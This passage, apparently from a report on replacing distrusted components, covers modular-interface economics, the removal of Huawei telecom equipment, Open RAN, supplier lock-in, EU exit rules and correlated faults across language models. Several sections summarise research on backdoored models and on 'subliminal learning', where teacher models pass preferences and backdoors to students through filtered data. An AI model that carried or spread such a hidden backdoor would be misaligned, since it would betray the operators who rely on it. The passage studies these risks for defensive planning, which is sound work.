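A third candidate would make the replacement worthwhile even at the higher cost. An open interface can therefore help both by reducing Z and by allowing more suppliers to offer candidates.

The formula somewhat understates the option's value because it subtracts Z even if the owner keeps the old module. If the owner can test the two candidates first and pay the 5 only if one is worth it, the option is worth about 1.6 instead of −0.2. This requires tests that give a fair result before anyone has adapted the rest of the system.

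The cost Z varies greatly between modules. *Valuing modularity as a real option* (Gamba and Fusari, 2009) contrasts two parts of a personal computer. A new graphics card usually works with the rest of the machine, but a new central processor often needs a new motherboard. In an AI application, a model that writes summaries may be like the graphics card. The model that produces stored embeddings is more like the processor, because changing it means recomputing all the embeddings.

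An operator can easily underestimate Z, the cost of changing other parts of the system to fit a replacement. Cai and Sullivan found in *A Value-Oriented Theory of Modularity in Design* that Baldwin and Clark's model left out indirect effects, where a change in one part forces a change in a second, which forces a change in a third. A new model might format its tool calls differently, so that engineers have to change the harness and then the program that reads the harness's logs. If the direct changes cost 2 and the indirect ones another 3, an option that seemed to be worth 2.8 when only the direct changes were counted is worth −0.2.

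The formula also assumes that testing reveals which candidate is best. *The Fundamental Theorem of Design Economics*, which extends the book's method, explicitly requires that someone be able to rank the results afterward. Nobody can do this reliably if a defect is hidden. Suppose each candidate has a 5% chance of containing a backdoor that the tests cannot detect and that would cause a loss of 100. The expected loss is 5, more than the 2.8 that the replacement seemed to be worth. Trying more candidates would improve the winner's expected performance but leave the risk of a backdoor at 5%.

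The old component may carry a larger risk of the same kind. If the operator thinks it has a 20% chance of a backdoor, replacing it reduces the expected loss from 20 to 5. That gain of 15 is much bigger than anything in the table, and it would justify a replacement that performed no better. But the gain depends on the operator's estimates of the two risks, and ordinary performance tests do little to improve those estimates.

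### A simpler test for an open interface

Few operators could estimate every term in Baldwin and Clark's formula. A simpler rule is that an open interface is worth building if:

cost of the interface < chance of needing a replacement × saving when one is needed

An interface that costs $2 million and would save $10 million if needed is worth building if the chance of needing it over the system's whole life is above 20%. A 3% risk each year adds up to about 26% over ten years, which is enough to justify this interface.

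The saving is the difference between the cost of replacing the component without the interface and the cost with it. This includes losses from any interruption in service that the interface would prevent, which may be the largest part, but excludes testing or retraining that the operator would have to pay for either way. If an interface for the B-52 radar cost the estimated $40 million to $60 million and would save an illustrative $500 million in an emergency, the Air Force would break even if the probability of that emergency were 8% to 12%, depending on the interface's cost.

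McGregor, Monteith and Zhang, in *Quantifying Value in Software Product Line Design*, apply similar reasoning to families of programs built from shared parts. They distinguish the cost of creating a place where engineers can exchange a part from the later cost of building and installing a new part. Their method also discounts future savings, because money saved in ten years is worth less than money spent today. They warn that many efforts to make software reusable have saved little money, and that some have raised costs, because the expected uses never came. But adding a replacement point to a finished product often means changing its basic architecture. They had tried their method only on invented figures, so it is better for organizing the decision than for producing precise answers.

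The rule may undervalue an interface because it leaves out the bargaining power that the interface gives customers who stay with their supplier. It may also overvalue an interface that nobody maintains, which will save less when a customer switches.

### Removing Huawei from US networks

A 2020 US law created a program to help phone and internet companies remove equipment, mainly from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, that the government considered a threat to national security. The equipment generally worked well, but the government was concerned that China could use it for spying or sabotage, so a newer version from the same supplier was not an acceptable replacement.

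The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) runs the program. Congress first provided $1.9 billion, but the companies' approved cost estimates came to $4.98 billion, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction* reports that the FCC could at first cover only about 39.5% of approved costs. Companies repeatedly told the FCC that the shortfall was delaying their work.

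In December 2024, Congress authorized the FCC to borrow the missing $3.08 billion, which it did in March 2025. The FCC then increased funding for companies with two million or fewer customers to 100% of their approved estimates and gave them until May 8, 2026, to finish. It repaid the loan with proceeds from a June 2026 sale of radio spectrum, which raised about $3.6 billion.

By mid-June 2026, more than six years after the law passed, these smaller companies had certified the work complete for 53 of their 126 applications, or 42%. Most of the others had received extensions. The FCC had approved about $1.49 billion in claims by the end of May, roughly 30% of the original estimates. The claims figure understates the work done, because companies file claims after they have spent the money.

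Money was no longer the main problem for most of them. The companies still at work reported four kinds of delay:

| Problem | Share of companies in the December 2025 report | Share in the June 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Getting replacement equipment | 17% | 35% |
| Shortage of workers | 9% | 15% |
| Weather | 4% | 15% |
| Permits and access to sites | Not given | 11% |

These increases may not mean that conditions got worse. Companies stop sending updates once they certify that they have finished, so the June figures may include a larger share of difficult projects. But some of the problems came from so many companies replacing equipment at once. Companies told the FCC that competition for the same products had made equipment harder to get, and that prices had risen since they applied.

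Customers leaving a widely used AI model could have a similar problem. If a government banned the model or someone found a backdoor in it, thousands of organizations might ask the same few suppliers for computing capacity and engineers in the same week. A customer's plan for switching models could fail because so many others were switching too. A customer could reduce this risk by reserving some capacity with a second supplier.

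Level 3, a large company that runs long-distance networks, has much less help. It received only the money left over, enough for 29.79% of its approved estimates, and has until May 27, 2027, to finish. The public funding has therefore removed most of the uncertainty for small companies but not for every company in the program.

The program also has to check that the old equipment is gone. Recipients must disconnect and dispose of it, and inspectors visit their sites. In May 2026, the FCC proposed a $14,000 penalty against Stealth Communications for refusing inspectors access to two premises. Removing a distrusted AI model would need similar checks for saved copies, access keys and automated jobs that still call it.

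### The British deadline

Britain at first tried to limit its dependence on Huawei rather than end it. In January 2020, the government decided to keep the company out of the most sensitive parts of 5G networks and cap its share of the rest at 35%. In May, the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around other parts, which would make the products' security much harder to assess.

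In July 2020, the British government banned the country's phone companies from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year and told them to remove all Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. It estimated that these and earlier restrictions would delay the 5G rollout by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion.

The government set a long deadline to avoid outages, accepting several more years of exposure to equipment it distrusted. BT and Vodafone had told a parliamentary committee that they needed at least five years, and preferably seven, and that rushing the work would leave some customers without a signal. An operator with a suspect AI model may have to make the same choice between exposure and disruption over days or weeks.

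In October 2022, the government made the 2027 deadline legally binding. It also gave operators until December 2023, instead of January, to remove Huawei from the core, the central systems that connect calls and manage customers' access. BT missed the December deadline because it had not finished moving some older 2G and 3G services.

Removing the 5G equipment often meant removing 4G equipment too. Early 5G networks relied on 4G networks, and phone companies usually bought both from the same supplier. A published standard described the link between the two, but suppliers' implementations did not work well together. Cai and Sullivan describe this kind of indirect effect. The case also shows that publishing a specification does not make products from different companies interchangeable.

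### Open RAN and how far phone companies have mixed suppliers

The British ban left the country's phone companies with two main suppliers of mobile equipment, Ericsson and Nokia. Governments and some phone companies promoted Open RAN as a way to attract more suppliers. RAN stands for radio access network, the part of a mobile network that connects phones to the rest of the network.

In a conventional network, the radio on the mast and the computer that processes its signals usually come from one company, because the connection between them is partly proprietary. Open RAN divides the work among a radio unit, a distributed unit that does the most time-sensitive processing, and a central unit that handles the rest. The O-RAN Alliance, which several large phone companies founded in 2018, publishes specifications for the connections between these units. A phone company could buy radios from one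 supplier and software from another, or replace the software and keep the radios. The design also includes a controller that can run other companies' programs, some of them based on AI, to adjust the network.

A few phone companies have mixed suppliers on a large scale. Rakuten Mobile opened a network in Japan in 2020 with software from Altiostar and radios from companies including Nokia and NEC. Rakuten had to do much of the integration itself, and in 2021 it agreed to buy Altiostar. Dish built a new network in the United States with several suppliers, but in August 2025 its parent company agreed to sell much of its spectrum to AT&T and use AT&T's network instead. Financial and regulatory pressures led to that decision, so it is weak evidence that the technology failed.

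Existing networks have been harder to open. Vodafone planned to use Open RAN at about 2,500 British sites, partly to replace Huawei, with software from Samsung and equipment from several other companies. In December 2023, AT&T announced a five-year contract with Ericsson worth up to $14 billion. AT&T aimed to carry 70% of its wireless traffic on equipment capable of using open interfaces by late 2026. Ericsson was to supply most of that equipment, with Fujitsu providing some radios. A network can meet the 70% target without many components from other suppliers, because the equipment only has to be capable of using open interfaces.

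Through 2025, it was more common for one large supplier to provide most of a network with open interfaces. The open interfaces still have some value, since AT&T could bring in another company's radios later without replacing everything. But that option is worth much less if no other company has tested its products with Ericsson's software. Buying from one company also spares the phone company from having to decide who is responsible when a call fails and each supplier blames another's component.

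Open interfaces may not lower prices if there are too few suppliers. Suppose company A can make a radio for 6 and the software for 10, while company B can make the radio for 10 and the software for 6. If their products don't work together, each complete system costs 16 to make, and competition pushes the price down to about 16. If the products work together, A can sell its radio and B its software for just under 10 each, so the customer pays about 20.

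This result comes from a model by the economist Michael Einhorn, and Farrell and Klemperer explain that it depends on having only two suppliers. If a third company can make each component for 7, the total price of the compatible components falls to about 14. Without compatibility, the third company could sell its complete system for just under 16. An open interface therefore works best when it attracts new suppliers, which has been slow to happen in mobile networks.

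Open RAN would not have removed most of the delays in the American program. Companies would still have needed equipment, workers, good weather and permission to climb the masts. Open RAN could have reduced how much they had to replace if they had already bought different parts from different suppliers. A phone company that had bought every part from Huawei would still have had to remove them all, even if the connections between them were open.

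### Where lock-in moves when models become interchangeable

If customers can easily exchange one AI model for another, model suppliers lose some of their power to raise prices, and other companies in the system may gain it. For example, Farrell and Klemperer cite an account of how Gillette and its rivals tried to make blades that fitted one another's razors, but razors that accepted only their own blades. Each company wanted switching to its products to be easy and switching away to be hard.

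Amazon, Google and Microsoft each offer AI models from several developers through their own cloud platforms. A customer can change models there without negotiating a new contract or moving its data, so a wider choice of models gives it less reason to leave the platform. A customer that also uses the platform's access controls, search tools and logging would have to replace them to move to another cloud.

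Integrators can gain the same kind of power, because a company that connects models to a customer's databases and procedures knows things about the system that the customer may never have written down. The Pentagon's dependence on Palantir for Maven is an example. A customer that pays an integrator to make its models replaceable should find out whether another integrator could take over the work.

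Stored data can tie a customer to a supplier even when exporting it is easy. An AI agent may build up months of notes about a company's clients and how its staff like to work. The supplier might export these notes as a text file, but another agent could interpret them differently or fail to distinguish the reliable ones. The customer should keep the original documents behind its embeddings so that a new supplier can embed them again.

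For companies that rely on agents, the harness may be the strongest source of lock-in. The differences in Claude Opus 5's results between harnesses showed that much of an agent's usefulness can lie outside the model. A supplier that develops its model and harness together can make a better product, but the model also becomes harder to replace. The customer may reasonably accept this, just as many phone companies prefer a network from one supplier. But it should compare the cost of replacing the whole agent, because the price of changing the model alone is a poor measure of lock-in.

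Some of this lock-in comes from the need to learn a new system and some from transaction costs. Farrell and Klemperer point out that transaction costs recur with every switch, whereas learning may not have to be repeated. A company that moves its data to a new cloud has to pay again to move it back. Staff who have learned two AI systems can return to the old one without relearning it, as long as they remember it, so regular practice with a second system permanently reduces this part of the lock-in.

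### Two European rules about leaving a supplier

The European Union has two laws that make it easier to leave a technology supplier. One of them, the Data Act, has applied since September 12, 2025, and covers cloud computing and other services that process customers' data over the internet. These services probably include many AI models that customers use through a cloud.

A customer covered by the Data Act can leave its provider with no more than two months' notice. The provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unworkable. Until January 12, 2027, it may charge only its own costs for the switch, including the cost of transferring the data out. After that date, it may not charge for switching.

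Customers that use two clouds at the same time get less help, because a provider may still charge them the cost of transferring data between the two after January 2027. This affects any operator that keeps a second supplier running in case it loses trust in the first.

The Data Act also requires companies that rent out basic computing infrastructure, such as servers and storage, to take reasonable steps to help a departing customer get comparable results from the same inputs on the new service. This comes close to requiring behavioral compatibility, but suppliers of finished software mainly have to provide open interfaces and let customers export their data in a common format. They do not have to make a competitor's model answer questions in the same way, and they can withhold their own trade secrets.

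In November 2025, the European Commission proposed lighter switching rules for some customized services and smaller providers under contracts signed before the Data Act began to apply. This would reduce providers' costs of changing old contracts, but it would also weaken protection for some of the most dependent customers, since customized services are often the hardest to leave.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 17, 2025, puts duties on the customer instead. Banks, insurers and other financial firms must have an exit strategy for every outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. The strategy must allow for the supplier failing or its service getting worse. The firm must identify alternatives, plan how to move the service and its data, and test the plan sufficiently. Its contract must also require the supplier to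 keep providing the service during a suitable transition period.

In November 2025, European regulators named 19 technology companies, including the largest cloud providers, as critical to the financial sector and brought them under direct supervision. Supervision may make these companies more reliable, but it does not give a bank another supplier to switch to. If several large banks name the same alternative in their exit plans, that supplier might be unable to serve them all at once, as happened when American phone companies ordered replacement equipment.

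The transition period is useful when a supplier raises its prices or discontinues a product. It helps much less if an attacker has compromised the supplier, because the bank would not want the service to continue. The bank would then need an alternative it could use immediately, or a way to do the most urgent work by hand. The exit plan test that DORA requires could show whether the bank has either, if it includes a day when the bank switches the supplier off without warning its staff.

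## When the replacement has the same fault

An operator who replaces a faulty component assumes that the new one is unlikely to have the same fault. Open interfaces and second suppliers make a replacement easier to install, but that helps little if this assumption is wrong. Programs written by different people tend to share some mistakes, and so do models from different companies.

### How a shared fault changes the odds

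Suppose that 10% of the models an operator could use have a certain fault, and the operator has just found it in the current one. If faults in different models are independent, the replacement has a 10% chance of having the fault too. If they are correlated, the chance is:

p + ρ(1 − p)

Here p is the share of models with the fault, and ρ is the correlation between two models. A correlation of 0 means the faults are independent, and 1 means either both models have the fault or neither does. The formula works as if the two models had a common origin with probability ρ. If they do, the replacement has the fault too. Otherwise, it has the usual chance p.

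With a correlation of 0.5, the replacement's chance of having the fault is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 55%. Even a correlation of 0.2 would nearly triple the risk, from 10% to 28%.

### Separately written programs that failed together

Engineers once hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program, running all the versions and using the majority's answer. The method, called N-version programming, works best if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes a test of whether they do. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200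 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million random cases.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right in 99% of cases. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, and in two of those cases eight failed together. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced only about 127 cases where two or more programs failed.

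About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and the shared faults involved students from both universities. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can disagree when a computer rounds the numbers.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and some of his former students blamed Knight and Leveson's result on poor development methods. In one of their own experiments, only one pair of the 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted was identical. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults was a mistake, because two programs with different faults can still fail on the same input. They also cited a NASA experiment, in which one of their critics had taken part,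 that used 20 programs from four universities and again found that failures were not independent.

Knight and Leveson did not claim that writing several versions was useless, and their result came from one small program. But Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that versions fail independently in the most critical uses, where reliability must be very high. If a system is allowed to fail only once in a billion hours, testers might have to run it for more than 100,000 years to see one failure.

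*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents from five suppliers or projects in place of the students. The agents wrote 69 programs in three programming languages, and 48 passed the 200 tests. Across a million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected. In 158 pairs of programs from different agents, both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same cases.

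One mistake caused many of these failures. The specification required checking whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size, but many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than necessary. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), that circle has a radius of 13, but a circle with a radius of 5 can contain them.

Three programs voting together still failed less often than a single program, with an average of 131 failures compared with 387. Voting therefore looks useful to an operator who wants protection against random mistakes. But an operator who replaces a program because of the circle mistake could end up with another that has it, since many of the alternatives did.

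### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, it took only the questions both had answered wrongly and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. This kept two accurate models from seeming similar just because both were usually right. In one dataset, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, the models' errors matched 60% of the time, whereas random errors would have matched a third of the time.

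Models from the same company agreed about 2 percentage points more often in that dataset. Accuracy had a larger effect. By the study's estimates, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average models. An operator that changes supplier may therefore get less protection than expected if it moves from one leading model to another.

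This measure leaves out the questions that only one model got wrong, so it does not directly give the chance that a replacement will repeat an error. *FinGREAT* (2026) allows a more direct estimate. It compared Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on 483 passages in a financial classification task. At least one model was wrong on 43 passages, and both were wrong on 27. Because the models were equally accurate, each made 35 errors. An operator who replaced either model with the other would have kept 27 of those errors, or 77%. If the models' errors had been independent, the operator would have kept about 7%.

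Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. By the formula above, each would repeat about 60% of another's errors. Across the six leading models in the study, errors were about as correlated between models from different suppliers (0.42) as between three of Google's Gemini models (0.40).

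The correlation between the leading models' errors and those of a group of small open-weight models was only 0.07. But the small models were wrong about three times as often, so this independence would not help an operator much. Under the same kind of calculation, a typical small model would still fail on about 43% of the cases a leading model gets wrong, compared with about 50% for another leading model, and would add many new errors.

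Some results suggest that different models' errors are more independent. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the errors of Claude and Gemini had a correlation of only 0.12 over 62 tasks, although a group of other models reached 0.90. In *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), two-thirds of Claude Opus 4.6's errors on research tasks came from misusing tools, while 84% of GPT-5.4's were reasoning errors. For code, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* that stronger models had more distinctive failures than weaker ones, but programs from different models still failed together far more often than chance would predict, especially on unusual inputs such as the largest number allowed.

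A more basic objection is that some questions are hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalyzed the data from the 2025 study and allowed for the difficulty of each question. Much of the correlation disappeared, and some became slightly negative. They warn that this may overcorrect, because the analysis has to infer difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the affected questions will look hard.

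A repeated error does the operator the same harm whether it occurs because the question is hard or because the models share an origin, although the remedy differs. A model with a different origin may avoid an inherited fault, but changing supplier will not help if the task is too hard for any current model.

### Where shared faults come from

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. It suggests three possible reasons: the developers all train their models on large parts of the public internet, use similar human feedback, and build on the same basic architecture. If thousands of websites repeat a false claim, several companies' models may learn it. An attacker who plants harmful text on popular sites could also get it into more than one developer's training data.

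Models from different companies can also be built from the same base model. Many companies take a model whose weights are public, train it further and sell it under a new name. A fault in the original may survive this training and appear in products from otherwise unconnected companies. Customers cannot always tell when this has happened. Kim and colleagues found that one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, but knew of no public statement that the two were related.

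The third route is distillation, where a developer trains one model on another's outputs. The new model can learn the first one's mistakes along with its skills. But distillation does not explain all the similarity between models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared only models from different developers, partly to exclude this effect, and still found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

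### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A developer that distills a model might try to remove the model's faults by deleting every training example that shows them. Experiments on "subliminal learning", which Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025, suggest that this can fail. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls, then ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. The student often starts to name owls as its favorite animal, although it has never seen the instruction about owls.

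In the 2025 experiments, the teacher's traits passed to the student only when both started from the same base model. This is probably because two copies of a model store information in the same way, so training one to imitate the other's numbers also moves its other traits in the same direction. The same numbers would have a different effect on a model with different weights.

Later results mostly support this condition. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between the OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found some transfer between different small models, but it was much weaker than between copies of the same model. When teacher and student were copies of the same Pythia model, 97% of the students showed a stronger preference than any student in the comparison group,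 typically by 35 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo models, only 14% did, typically by 2.5 points.

*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that copies of one model passed on backdoors and skills in this way, as well as harmless preferences. A student trained on a teacher's answers to unrelated instructions counted letters with 59.8% accuracy, about 32 points above the base model. A student from a different model family barely improved.

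The training method also strongly affects how much of a trait transfers from teacher to student. Feng and colleagues trained student models on about 26,000 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats. A student whose weights could all change freely named cats as its favorite only 3% of the time. A student trained with low-rank adaptation, which allows only limited changes to the weights, did so 87% of the time. Restricting how much the model could change made the transfer stronger here, so such restrictions are not necessarily safer.

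These experiments used traits researchers had added on purpose, so they do not show how often real faults spread this way. They are most relevant to an operator that accepts the same supplier's next version. If the supplier starts from the same base model and trains it on the faulty model's outputs, filtering those outputs may not remove the fault. An operator that trains another company's model on the old model's answers faces less risk from subliminal learning, but the new model can still learn any errors visible in those answers.

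### What the old model leaves behind

Even a replacement without the fault may have to work with material that the old model produced or changed. This happened with the agents that picked up their predecessors' habits from shared records.

| What remains | How it can carry the fault | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Code the old model wrote | It runs the same way whichever model is in use | Find it through version records, then review or rewrite the riskiest parts |
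| Memories and notes | The new model may treat them as facts or instructions | Start again, or restore only what a person has checked |
| Records the old model altered | They look like ordinary business data | Compare them with backups from before it had access |
| Answers saved for training | The next model learns their errors | Leave them out, or check them against another source |
| Grades and labels | They can reward the old model's mistakes | Have people grade a sample again |

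Suppose a company's model invents a refund rule and adds it to the customer notes. The company replaces the model, but the new one uses the same notes to answer questions, so it repeats the rule, with a citation. The new model is correctly reporting what it found, but the company might conclude that it invents rules too.

An operator who uses the old model, or a closely related model, to test the replacement may also miss the errors that the two share. Kim and colleagues found that when one model grades another, it tends to accept wrong answers that it would have given itself. Graders therefore overestimated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company.

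Cleanup is easier if the operator knows when the fault began. If an attacker altered the model in June, the operator can concentrate on what it produced from June onward. A fault from training was there from the first day, so all of the model's work is suspect. Either way, the operator needs records that show which model wrote or changed each item.

### Finding out whether the model is at fault

When an AI system gives a bad answer, the cause may be the model, its prompt, the data, a tool or the person using it. Some of the failures that Ron and colleagues studied came from a specification that was unclear about how to measure an angle. Two reasonable methods gave different results in borderline cases, so a different programmer, human or AI, could easily have had the same problem.

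To test whether a model is causing a failure, an operator can replace only the model and see whether the failure disappears. If it does, the old model was probably at least part of the cause, although the operator should repeat the test because answers vary by chance. If the failure remains, the result is harder to interpret because the fault could be elsewhere in the system or in both models.

Suppose an operator replaces a model after a failure, initially thinking the fault is equally likely to be in the model or in the rest of the system. If the fault is in the rest of the system, the failure will continue after the replacement. If it is in the model, and the two models' faults are independent, the new model has a 10% chance of sharing it. A continued failure then raises the probability that the fault is in the rest of the system to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or 91%. If the models' faults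 have a correlation of 0.5, the new model's chance of sharing the fault is 55%, and a continued failure raises the probability to only 65%. An operator who ignored the correlation would be too confident that the old model was not at fault.

The operator can learn more by also changing the prompt, data or tools one at a time while keeping the same model. For an agent, this includes trying a different harness, which might have revealed the cause of the CAPTCHA incident. Inspecting what the model received is often quicker. In the refund example, reading the customer notes would show whether they caused the fault.

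A supplier can also change a model without telling its customers, which makes failures hard to reproduce. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested models on eligibility rules with several layers of exceptions. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on one set of rules rose from 89.7% in March to 98.5% in April, under the same model name and with no new version announced. An operator investigating a March error in April might have found nothing wrong. Saving the full input, output and date of each request would at least preserve evidence of what happened. Installing the model on the operator's own computers avoids these unannounced changes.

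### Choosing a model with a different history

An operator can reduce the risk of a shared fault by choosing a model with a different base model, different training data and no training on the old model's outputs. The supplier's name is only a rough guide to this, so it is better to ask the supplier for provenance records, which list the base model, the main sources of data, and any other models that wrote, filtered or labeled that data. Suppliers may refuse to share these details, or may not know them all, since text from the public internet increasingly includes other models' output.

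The operator can also look for similarities in the models' behavior. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by compressing their answers to ordinary questions. Two models share patterns of writing if their answers take up much less space when compressed together than separately. After a correction for how often each character appeared, the least similar pairs had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs. The relationship was consistent across ten benchmarks but fairly weak, so the method is more useful for making a shortlist than for approving a model.

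Operators with a good record of past failures have a simpler option. They can give each candidate the cases the old model got wrong and count how many of those errors it repeats. This measures the overlap on the operator's own work and requires no information from the supplier. The operator still has to test ordinary cases, because a model that avoids the old errors may fail on cases the old model got right.

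### Testing for the known fault

An operator who knows what went wrong will usually learn more from testing the replacement for that fault than from asking about the replacement's origins. Suppose a test detects the fault in 90% of the models that have it and never rejects a sound one. A replacement with a 55% chance of the fault would have only an 11% chance after passing, because 0.055 / (0.055 + 0.45) is about 0.11. That is roughly the risk for an untested model whose faults are independent of the original's.

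A second, equally good test would reduce the risk to about 1%, but only if it could detect the faulty models that the first one missed. Two tests that use the same examples, or the same model as grader, may well miss the same faulty models.

Testing the replacement works best for faults that the operator can trigger at will, such as a tendency to invent refund rules, and is much less reliable for a backdoor that responds only to a phrase the attacker chose. A narrow test can also miss a closely related fault. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) found that student models sometimes acquired a trait similar but not identical to the teacher's. The operator should therefore vary the test cases, for example by checking for invented delivery promises as well as refund rules.

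Inspecting a model's weights directly may eventually help. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) examined how training had changed a student model's weights and identified traits the student had acquired, without using the training data. This method requires access to the weights before and after training, which customers of a hosted model do not have.

### Falling back to a simpler system or to people

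When no available model is clearly free of the fault, the operator can use something that works differently. The Simplex design does this for machines by keeping a simple, verified backup. For decisions that follow written rules, such as eligibility for a benefit, *Confidently Wrong* recommends turning the rules into ordinary code. The code gives the same answer every time, and people can inspect it. It may still contain errors, and it cannot handle questions its authors did not foresee.

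Another possibility is to run two different systems and stop when they disagree. Knight and Leveson described two early examples in their 1986 paper. The Airbus A310 had two programs controlling the flaps and slats on its wings. If their results differed too much, the system disconnected and the crew followed backup procedures. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals, which turned red if the programs disagreed. This approach needs a safe state to fall back to, and it gives no warning when both programs make the same mistake.

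People can take over work that is too varied for fixed rules, but they are slower and, as the students' programs showed, can make the same mistakes as one another. They also need enough practice to do the job without the model. A call center that handles millions of chats a month could not suddenly move them all to its staff, but it could send them the refund questions and let the replacement answer the rest while it checks whether the new model also invents refund rules.
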